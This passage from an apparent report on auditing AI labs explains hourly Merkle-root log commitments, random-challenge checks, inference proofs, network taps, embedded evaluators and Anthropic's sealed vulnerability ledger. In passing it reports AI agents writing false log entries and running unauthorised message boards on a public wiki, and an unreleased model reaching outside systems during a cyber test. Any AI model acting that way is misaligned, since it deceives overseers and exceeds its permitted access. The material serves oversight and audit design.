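The critics are right that the evidence falls short of proof, and the investigators do not claim otherwise. But the random test exposed a large gap in the records OpenAI first supplied, and OpenAI then filled most of it. To hide an agent from the final test, someone would have had to remove both its transcript and its messages. Hourly commitments to the logs would not have settled everything either, because OpenAI would have committed to the agents' false entries along with the true ones.

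Another incident shows that a sample can reveal little about events outside its scope. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes how two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the web in late August for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers, which agents had turned into a message board in May. Their evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was circumstantial, resting largely on account names and traffic from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. But Reuters, whose reporting TNW relies on, found that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

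An auditor could have opened every transcript from July and learned nothing about those edits. The researchers found them because the wiki kept a public record that OpenAI did not control. Such outside records are valuable, but an auditor can't count on an undisclosed incident leaving one.

### Committing to a log every hour

A lab can remove some of the uncertainty about whether its records are complete by committing to its logs as events happen. It adds each new record to the end of a numbered log. At fixed times, such as every hour, it publishes the root of a Merkle tree that covers the whole log so far, even if nothing has happened since the last root. Nobody has to decide whether an hour was important enough to record, and outsiders can see at once if a root is missing.

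The lab also has to show that it has only added to the log since it published the last root. In the earlier example, the lab had four records and published the root k. Suppose it adds four more in the next hour. It builds a second tree for them, with the root m, then hashes k and m together and publishes the result, n. To show that the first four records are still in place, it reveals m. The auditor hashes k with m and compares the result with n. If the lab had changed or deleted any of the first four records, it could not produce an m that makes the two match. The public logs of website certificates that Laurie and colleagues specify use the same kind of proof for logs of any size.

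Hourly roots would have helped in July. The first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July, 12 days before OpenAI made its copy. The roots would have committed the lab to the board's contents within an hour of each message, and a copy with later deletions would not have matched them. But a hash cannot restore a deleted message, so the lab would also need a second copy that the agents could not reach.

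The program that writes the log should also run outside the agents' control and sign each record with a key that they do not hold. Otherwise, an agent could put a false record in the log before the lab commits to it, and the record would still pass the auditor's check that nothing has changed since the commitment.

The right interval between published roots depends on who might rewrite the records. A lab that rewrites them to protect its reputation usually does so after it learns of a problem, so an hour is short enough. An AI agent can act within seconds, which calls for a shorter interval. The lab could publish a root every 50 milliseconds, or 1.7 million roots a day, and this would add up to only about 55 megabytes of data. Calculating that many roots for a large log takes more work, but each one needs only the new records and a few stored hashes.

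### What regular roots might reveal

AI developers may object that these commitments would leak business information. If a lab published one hash for each agent it ran, competitors could count the hashes to track the growth in its use of AI labour and see how far activity drops at weekends. A large drop would suggest that the agents still need a lot of human direction.

Publishing roots on a fixed schedule mostly hides how many records the lab adds, because a SHA-256 root is 32 bytes long whether the lab added a million records in the past hour or none. Anyone who sees an opening can still roughly estimate the size of the log, because openings contain more hashes as the log grows. The lab can hide this too by filling the log with dummy records up to a fixed size.

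A more cautious lab could send the roots only to an auditor and a time-stamping service. Competitors would learn nothing from the roots, but the public would have to trust those two to confirm that the lab had kept only one series of them. The lab could reduce the need for that trust by publishing one root a day that covers all the hourly ones.

The schedule lets an auditor detect a missing root, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of missing records. A lab could run its 100 embarrassing tests on a computer with logging switched off and still publish every root on time. To detect those tests, the auditor needs an independent count of what the lab's computers did.

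One way to check is to compare the computing time in the records with the total the lab had available. A lab with 10,000 GPUs has 240,000 GPU-hours available each day. If the logged work adds up to 228,000, the lab has to explain the other 12,000 as idle time, breakdowns or maintenance. Over a 30-day month, this 5 percent gap would come to 360,000 GPU-hours, which could hide a sizeable training run. The auditor could narrow the gap with cloud bills or electricity meter readings, which the lab doesn't produce itself. But 100 short tests may take only a few GPU-hours, which would be hard to tell apart from ordinary idle time. Counting computing time is therefore much better at exposing undeclared training than at exposing selective reporting of tests.

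### Is the public using the model that passed?

An auditor might check one model while the lab gives its customers another. The customers' model might be smaller, compressed to save money, or trained further after the audit. The auditor cannot rule this out by sending questions under its own name, because the lab could recognise them and pass them to the audited model.

*IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, applies commit-before-challenge auditing to this problem. The provider commits to its outputs as it serves them. An auditor then selects a few at random, and the provider has to prove cryptographically that the agreed model produced them. Because the provider has already answered, it can no longer switch models for the selected requests. The method is meant to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, compress the agreed one too far or overstate how many tokens they processed.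 In tests, it reduced the number of requests the provider could handle by less than 1 percent.

The method needs little compute because the usual 299 random checks are enough to catch a provider that substitutes another model in 1 percent of cases, however many requests it answers. At 131 seconds per proof, based on zkLLMPoT's timings for a 13-billion-parameter model, 299 proofs would take one GPU about 11 hours. Catching rarer substitutions would take far more checks, so the method is much better at catching a company that cuts costs across its whole service than one that treats a few selected users differently.

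A faster check would allow larger samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, proposes checking random parts of the calculation instead of proving all of it. A language model produces its answer through many layers, each calculating new values from those in the layer before. The provider puts all these intermediate values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The auditor picks a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider opens only the values along them. This takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof.

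The saving weakens the guarantee. A single check may miss a false value, so the auditor needs repeated checks and a penalty for failure. The method also assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different intermediate values. Tests on an image network and on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, supported this assumption. Several attempts to forge matching values failed, but a cleverer forgery might still succeed.

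Neither method can check an answer that the provider left out of its commitment. Customers could detect such omissions because they have their own copies of their questions and the answers they received. The provider could sign a receipt for each answer and publish a root at the end of the day, and any customer could then ask for the opening that matches their receipt. If the provider had omitted 1 percent of its answers, and 299 customers with randomly chosen receipts asked for openings, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one request would go unanswered. Like voters' checks on a voting machine, this works only if some people bother to check.

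Customers cannot help an auditor check the records of a model that is used only inside the lab. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype, and only the lab's own staff and computers held a direct record of its work. To cover internal use, an auditor has to monitor the lab's computers.

### Watching the cables between the chips

Large AI models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so a lab cannot train or run one without sending traffic over cables. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, and *Six Layers of Verification* (2025), a study of how states could verify AI agreements, describe schemes that use this fact.

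A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, hashes everything that passes and commits to it at regular intervals. The lab declares what each group of chips was doing. A random challenge then selects some chips and a time period, and the lab supplies the program and data it says they were using. An auditor reruns this work in a secure facility and checks whether the resulting traffic has the same hash. If the chips were doing something else, the hashes will not match.

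In the other methods, the auditor samples from a list of records that the lab compiled, so an undeclared job can't be drawn. Here, the auditor samples from every combination of cable and hour, and the lab has to account for each one drawn. The map in the proposed North Korean escrow similarly has an entry for every point, whether or not there is a site there.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 cables with taps. In a 30-day month, the auditor can choose from 7.2 million combinations of cable and hour. If the lab uses 100 of the cables for a secret job that lasts one day, the job occupies 2,400 of these combinations, or one in 3,000. About 9,000 random challenges would give the auditor a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. They would cover only about an eighth of a percent of the month's traffic, although each rerun might also need data from neighbouring chips.

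The lab could not store all the traffic, because a cable that carries 400 gigabits per second can carry over 4 petabytes a day. It would have to keep checkpoints and recreate the traffic when challenged, and the hashes would match only if the rerun was identical to the last bit. Xia and colleagues achieved exact reruns for fine-tuning, but this slowed the training, and nobody has yet shown that it works across thousands of chips.

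Network operators routinely copy traffic with taps, and hashing is standard, but no tap yet exists that both the lab and the auditor can trust. The lab needs to know that the tap will not leak the model, and the auditor needs to know that the lab has not bypassed it or fed it false traffic. Nobody has built the complete system of taps, commitments and secure reruns for a large AI data centre. *Six Layers of Verification* acknowledges that many of the technologies it describes have yet to be built or stress-tested. The training proof that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose also depends on somebody monitoring the network.

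Even a perfect tap covers only the building where it is installed, and a lab could rent chips elsewhere under another name. *Six Layers of Verification* therefore combines monitoring devices with security features built into the chips and measures that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer could report a second data centre that no sample from the first would reveal.

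### Who could issue the challenges now?

In late 2026, several outside organisations gained enough access to AI developers to carry out parts of such an audit. Anthropic went furthest, announcing on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own results and Anthropic cannot veto them (see also Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can require redactions.

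METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

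Someone who can search a company's internal systems directly can choose what to look at without asking anyone to prepare a file. METR's team at Anthropic should therefore be able to draw its own samples from the systems it can reach, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do in July and August. But METR's team could not tell from access alone whether someone had removed a record before the search.

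OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them.

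Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its terms of access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning, and see selected tests, safety documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. They must ask OpenAI for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

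This gives Transluce some choice within the material that OpenAI provides, but OpenAI decides what to provide. The terms do not require OpenAI to commit to a full list of tests or transcripts before Transluce chooses from it. A public record of refusals is a useful partial substitute because it would show when OpenAI refused to open a particular set of records, but it does not help with records that Transluce does not know exist.

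Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its staff will have access to at least one. The model that drove the July attack was an internal model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another one, it could not tell the public. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or control during training, testing and internal use, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Their access is also limited to an agreed scope, but Apollo Research may explain those limits publicly. The July incident would have appeared during internal use, so of the OpenAI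 pilots, this one examines the area closest to the gap in coverage.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. That would give an audit its first step, a precise claim. For the second step, the developer could commit to its logs by sending the evaluators a root of them every hour. The evaluators could then use a later beacon value to choose which records to open, and publish how many they drew and how many the developer failed to produce. Neither number would reveal what the records contain, so the developer would have little reason to redact either number.

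## What does a sealed red-team finding prove?

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Its findings are riskier to publish than ordinary test results, because attackers can use a detailed description of an unfixed flaw to exploit it. If the team withholds the description, outsiders have only the team's word that the flaw exists. With a commitment, the team can publish a hash of the finding immediately and reveal the finding itself after the flaw is fixed.

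Anthropic has used this method since April 2026 for flaws that its models found in other people's software. These flaws are easier to check than most findings about AI models, because anyone can test an old version of an open-source program.

### Fifteen hashes in April

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so they can secure important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so the post described only a few in detail.

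One of these was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers. Publishing such details early would help attackers. The risk continues after a patch comes out, because many machines go without it for some time and attackers can learn from the patch where to look. In one test on Linux flaws that already had patches, Mythos Preview built a working attack in under a day for less than $2,000. Anthropic therefore follows an industry convention of waiting to publish details until 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

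Waiting to release details makes claims harder to check. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also found something "fishy" in its figures, because almost none of the reported flaws had a patch. Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged in April that the missing details made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published 15 SHA-3 hashes, eight of working attacks and seven of written reports. They noted that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the files "could be empty".

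They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the affected party. In its main announcement, Anthropic gave no number of days and promised to reveal the details once a fix was in place. The two promises conflict if nobody fixes a flaw. The hash commits them to the document's contents but not to a publication date, which depends only on the promise.

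For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. The post does not give the reporting dates, so outsiders cannot work out the exact deadlines. It still showed all 15 hashes on 17 July, but flaws reported after 4 March were not yet due. It is unclear which hashes, if any, Anthropic has opened.

One hash covers a report on a critical flaw in a cryptography library. The flaw, which became public on the day of the post, lets an attacker bypass certificate checks. Anthropic has since listed two published flaws that could fit this description, one in Botan and one in wolfSSL. A reader would need the opened report to know which one it describes.

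### A ledger with thousands of entries

On 22 May, Anthropic launched a public dashboard with a ledger of commitments. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, counted up to 1,611 entries the next day. Coopersmith also pointed out that "disclosed" on this dashboard means Anthropic has told the software's maintainers, not necessarily the public.

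Each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of a file about one finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the file contains:

- the finding's identifier, title and type of bug
- the software project, and the version and location of the faulty code
- when Anthropic discovered the flaw and created the record
- severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
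- the SHA-256 hash of a file that demonstrates the flaw

The list does not include a salt. This hardly matters for a complete entry, because a guesser would have to reproduce pages of text word for word. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if it does not know the answer or chooses not to commit to it, and a file with mostly empty fields would be easier to guess. Adding a salt would remove this risk with almost no extra work.

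Anthropic reveals an entry in three stages. Before it tells the maintainers, it publishes only the hash and a commitment date. After it sends the report, it adds the entry's status, the severity ratings and the discovery date. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of bug and normally publishes the committed file. Anyone can then hash the file, follow the steps on the old version of the software, and check whether the flaw is real. The file is much weaker evidence of whether the model found the flaw without help or how many attempts it needed.

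Anthropic's rules also say it never removes a hash. If it withdraws a finding, the hash and date stay on the page, struck through if Anthropic had not yet revealed the finding. This stops the company from quietly dropping its mistakes. But readers usually can't tell why it withdrew a sealed entry. The finding may have been wrong, somebody may have already known about the flaw, or Anthropic may have edited the file, which creates a new hash and a new entry. If Anthropic withdraws a finding it has already revealed, the full report normally stays on the page, marked as withdrawn. Anthropic withholds the report only if it also cancels the reveal, and it still keeps the hash and identifiers.

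Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws counted before any checking. The ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629.

Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2 percent to be real. That figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. It is weak evidence about the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the same independent check.

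### What VulnCheck could not reconcile

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security vendor that sells data on software flaws, has compared the ledger with Anthropic's other figures three times. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, but most of its comparisons use numbers anyone can look up. The table compares the number of patched findings Anthropic claimed on the dashboard with the number Garrity found marked as fixed in the ledger.

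| Date of check (2026) | Candidates | Ledger entries | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 23,019 | 1,611 | 97 | 27 |
| September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 421 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 629 | 217 |

Garrity (2026) also noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the FreeBSD flaw from the April post was missing from the ledger. Ten sealed entries had passed the 90-day deadline, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic then did not update the ledger for about three months.

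In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's lists did not match. The main ledger contained 82 CVE numbers (public identifiers for software flaws), while the separate CVE list contained 70. Anthropic had also updated the ledger in bulk, so the "public reveal" date on an entry was not the day it became public.

If Anthropic keeps a finding sealed for 45 days after its patch, we should expect some gap between the patched and fixed columns, but the wait can't explain all of it. All 421 patches in the September figure existed by 8 September, so the wait would have ended by 23 October for every one of them. On 2 November, the ledger still showed only 217 findings as fixed. Some of the 421 may have been duplicates, and Anthropic's policy allows exceptions to the wait, but the company's published corrections do not explain the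 difference.

When VulnCheck published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had marked about 1,650 ledger entries as duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that it entered twice, so the increase shows that it counted carelessly. Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but it isn't evidence of that.

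Volunteers may take months to deal with a report, so the low number of fixes is not evidence of false findings either. The response from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is better evidence. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Stenberg judged that 19 of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. VulnCheck counts the other nine as undecided. One project out of 680 is not a fair sample, but the result shows why a count of reports is a poor measure of real flaws.

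Anthropic has corrected several of these problems. The ledger now includes the FreeBSD flaw and the CVE number of a flaw in Ghost, a publishing program. Garrity had found that number missing in June. The Ghost flaw now appears under a different finding identifier, and since the identifier is part of the committed file, the file's hash must be different too. Anthropic's rules on edits and duplicates would allow this, but a reader would need to see both entries to know what happened.

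After August, Anthropic also changed the label on one of the dates in its findings from "Reported to tracker" to "Discovered or logged". In November it lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, because it had been counting duplicates. It keeps some kinds of error visible. For example, it crosses out a wrong CVE number instead of deleting it.

Anthropic took longer to address the missed deadlines. On 16 November 2026, it acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* that some high- and critical-severity findings were past their deadline and still unpublished. It gave the maintainers 30 more days and said it would then publish the findings.

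For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic is shortening the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Outsiders should then be able to check entries sooner. But *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes these deadlines as targets and allows extensions, so Anthropic still has considerable control over when it opens an entry.

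### Dates that only Anthropic can confirm

When the ledger opened, Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date" without revealing the finding. By November the company claimed only that readers could check details it published later against the hashes. It also warned that the "date committed" comes from its own records, and that it may have computed or listed the hash after that date.

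An entry dated 1 March therefore does not show that the hash existed on that day. An outsider can date the hash only from the day somebody other than Anthropic first saved a copy of the page with the hash on it. The hashes in the April post are better evidence of timing, because anyone who saved the post when it came out can confirm when they appeared.

The date of a sealed finding matters most when someone else fixes the flaw first. In September, Garrity counted 18 published findings that had a patch before Anthropic reported them. The model may have found these flaws independently, or it may have had access to the patch. An independently dated hash from before the patch would show that Anthropic already had the finding, but Anthropic's own records can't prove this to anyone who doubts them.

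Anthropic could fix this for new entries with little effort. It publishes a single hash of the data behind the dashboard with each dated snapshot. If those data include the whole ledger, the company could send that hash to an independent time-stamping service, which would reliably establish that every entry in the snapshot existed by the stamped date.

### Letting somebody else choose the entry

The ledger has commitments and openings but no challenge, because each entry opens when its disclosure window closes and outsiders can't choose which ones to see. Most of the entries Anthropic has opened so far describe flaws that maintainers have fixed. Maintainers tend to fix real flaws, so the opened entries probably look better than the sealed ones. A reader who found nothing wrong in any opened entry would still know little about the sealed ones.

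A random challenge would correct this without requiring anyone to publish an unpatched flaw. Anthropic would show the chosen entries to an inspector bound to secrecy, preferably one it does not pay. The inspector would check the hashes, try to reproduce the flaws on an isolated computer, and publish only how many entries passed.

Suppose 10 percent of the entries are unsupported, meaning that the file is empty or describes a flaw the inspector can't reproduce. An inspector who opens 30 entries at random would find at least one unsupported entry about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). The inspector should first exclude entries marked as withdrawn or duplicate, which leaves 5,276 by VulnCheck's count. If all 30 passed, up to about 500 of the 5,276 could still be unsupported. If only 1 percent were unsupported, the inspector would find one about a quarter of the time by opening 30, and would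 need to open about 290 for a 95 percent chance.

Anthropic would first have to say what it claims about each entry. It already warns that findings it sent directly to maintainers may include false alarms, so an inspector who sampled from all the entries would probably find some quickly, and they would not be evidence of dishonesty. A fairer audit would sample separately from the findings that outside firms confirmed and from those that nobody had checked. It would apply the strict test only to the confirmed findings, and use the unchecked ones to estimate how many reports are false alarms.

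Maintainers could do part of this work with no risk to secrecy, because they already have the report on their own software. Anthropic could send each maintainer the committed file along with the report, and the maintainer could hash the file and look for that hash in the ledger. If no entry matched, the maintainer would have found an omission.

None of these checks would reveal a finding that Anthropic neither entered nor reported. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so at least 30,600 of the 37,966 candidates, about four in five, have no entry. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave an ordinary reason for this in October: the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates because it lacked the people to check them. But false alarms, or a flaw that the company preferred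 to keep to itself, could go unnoticed in the same backlog.

Anthropic could narrow the gap by having its software commit to every candidate as soon as a model produces it. An inspector could then sample the backlog and estimate what share of the candidates are real flaws. To check whether the ledger covers published flaws, the inspector could use a list that Anthropic did not write. VulnCheck has linked 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic using both public records and the ledger. The inspector could sample the ones found in public records and ask for the matching ledger entries, much as Garrity noticed that a FreeBSD flaw was missing.

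### Jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities

Anthropic has a reason to report many flaws in other people's software, since each one advertises its model. The main risk is that it claims too much. Commitments are good at exposing this, because opening an entry shows whether it is empty or false. A lab that attacks its own model, by contrast, has an incentive to report few problems, and the easiest way to do that is to leave some out. The ledger's rules against removing a hash don't prevent this, because they don't apply to findings whose hashes were never published.

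An outside red team can reduce this risk by making the commitment itself. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The tester publishes a salted hash of the finding, sends the full version to the lab, and gets a signed receipt. If the lab later says nobody told it about the problem before release, the tester can show a regulator the finding and the receipt. This doesn't cover problems found by the lab's own staff, unless they also have to lodge their findings with someone outside the company.

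A sealed report of a software flaw can be opened once users have installed the patch, because the flaw is then less dangerous. A jailbreak may never reach that point. The lab may block one wording while a variant still works, and the same trick may work on another company's model. If the model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. With a dangerous-capability result, such as a transcript in which a model gives correct instructions for making a weapon, there may be nothing to patch, and the instructions would be as harmful in ten years as they are now.

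A commitment to a red-team finding may have to stay sealed for good, so keeping its contents hidden matters more than it does for a flaw that becomes public in a few months. A jailbreak can be a single sentence, and attackers could find it by testing guesses against an unsalted hash. Even with a salt, a published hash that nobody will ever open proves very little to the public. It becomes useful when a trusted inspector, such as a government institute, can demand to see the file.

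A lab could also let the public check the harmless parts of the file without revealing the rest. Anthropic hashes each finding as one file, so the public can check it only if Anthropic reveals the whole file. If a lab salted each field separately and put the fields in a Merkle tree, it could reveal the date, the model version and the severity rating while keeping the prompt and the answer sealed. The public could then confirm that the lab had rated a problem "critical" before it released the model, but would still need the inspector to confirm that the problem was real.

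To confirm that a jailbreak worked, the inspector needs the model as well as the prompt. Anyone can download an old version of FreeBSD to check a bug in it, but only the lab has the weights of a closed model, and it may retire the version with the flaw. The lab would have to commit to the weights, system prompt and settings, and keep them for as long as the finding could be challenged. A jailbreak may work once in five attempts or once in a thousand, so the finding should state how many attempts the tester made and how many succeeded. The inspector should then repeat the test enough times to check that rate.

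Severity is harder to check because it depends on judgement. Raters disagree even about software flaws. Among the ledger findings that had both ratings in September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The outside firms' ratings were closer to Claude's, and by November they matched exactly on 88 percent of 1,868 findings. But of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms rated only 170 critical. Anthropic says the ratings differ because maintainers and firms know things about each project that Claude does not.

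Judging a jailbreak is harder still, because the rater has to decide how much the answer would help someone who wants to do harm, compared with what that person could find elsewhere. Experts may reasonably disagree about this. A commitment cannot settle the disagreement, but it can stop the lab from changing its standard afterward. The lab can commit to its rating scale before testing starts, and to each rating and its reasons before deciding whether to release the model. An inspector can then have other experts rate a random sample without seeing the lab's scores, and publish how often they rated a problem as more serious than the lab did.

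## Which safety case claims about alignment can be committed to, and which cannot?

Before a developer releases a model, someone must judge whether the test scores, training records and red-team findings show that it is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out that judgement in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as a structured argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

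Many claims in a safety case concern alignment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. A lab can commit to the evidence for some alignment claims, such as a claim about how often the model fails a particular test. For others, such as a claim that the model has no hidden goals, nobody yet knows what the lab should commit to.

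### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Suppose a lab wants a model to write code for its researchers. The objective might be that the model hardly ever misleads them about whether the code works. The evidence might be a trial of 3,000 tasks in which it never misled them. The argument is the set of reasons the trial supports the objective, for example that the tasks resemble the researchers' real work and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The scope limits the conclusion to this version of the model and this kind of work.

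A commitment can fix the evidence and the wording of the argument, but it can't make the argument sound. If the model behaves better in trials than in real work, an auditor could confirm all 3,000 results and the researchers could still be misled.

According to the same paper, a developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause one. The paper predicted that developers would rely on the first argument until models became much more dangerous. The third argument depends most on alignment and is the hardest to audit.

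In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

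Outsiders cannot tell whether a safety case OpenAI shows them a year after a review is the one it relied on in that review. The company could fix this by putting each claim, argument and piece of evidence in a Merkle tree and publishing the root before the review. If something then went wrong, OpenAI could not secretly add a warning to the original case.

### A safeguard that changed before a release

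OpenAI changed its safeguards in August and September 2026 as it prepared to release its model Astra. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before deployment for any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. A model with "Critical" capability needed them during development as well.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced tighter controls on network access, permissions, and the sandboxes that isolate models from other systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite its safety rules, which it considered outdated. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first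 model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach that level, but changed its assessment after gathering more evidence and running more tests.

Committing to the framework in advance would have added little, because the text was already public and anyone could compare versions. The framework doesn't explain how OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, points out that it doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. One of the framework's thresholds is an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Two people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached it. If OpenAI had committed to its tests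 and pass marks before it tested Astra, outsiders could later have checked whether it changed them.

In this case there was little reason to suspect OpenAI of doing so, because the higher rating meant more work for the company. A commitment would matter much more if a lab said a model might be Critical, ran more tests, and then concluded that it was not. Outsiders would want to know whether the lab had planned those extra tests or had kept testing until it got the answer it wanted.

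A commitment would not have made OpenAI follow its rules. Its leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. Holding the company to its old safeguards would also have been a mistake, because they had failed to keep a model away from outside systems. A lab should be free to change its rules as long as it keeps the earlier version public and explains the change.

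### Six kinds of claim

The claims in a safety case for a coding assistant might fall into six kinds. The table gives an example of each.

| Claim | What the lab commits to | Challenge | Check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: "These are the weights we tested" | Hash of the weights, system prompt and settings | Random servers and times | Hash the files in use, or replay some answers | Whether the model is safe |
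| Procedure: "We ran this test on every checkpoint" | The test, and a log of checkpoints and results | Random checkpoints | Rerun the test | Unlogged checkpoints, or a poor test |
| Measured behaviour: "It falsifies results in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks" | The model, grader, pass mark and source of tasks | Fresh random tasks | Run and grade them | Other kinds of task, and test recognition |
| Future action: "We will withdraw it if our monitoring fails" | The wording, deadline and criteria | The event or deadline | Compare the lab's conduct with the wording | The lab can break its promise |
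| Absence: "Nobody can get it to build a cyberweapon" | The model, and a record of the methods tried | New methods chosen by outside experts | See whether any of them works | Methods that nobody tried |
| Inner properties: "It has no hidden goals" | At best, a measurement that may be related | Fresh inputs | Repeat the measurement | Whether it measures goals at all |

Identity and procedure claims suit the method best because they concern files and events. Suppose a lab saved 400 checkpoints and skipped the test on 20 of them. An auditor who picks 55 at random has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. But the lab could run the skipped tests after the challenge and get genuine results, so the auditor has to find each result in a log that the lab committed to before the challenge.

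A promise must be worded precisely enough for someone to check later. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a fairly good example. In February 2026, the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic said it would judge success by comparing the two sets of findings.

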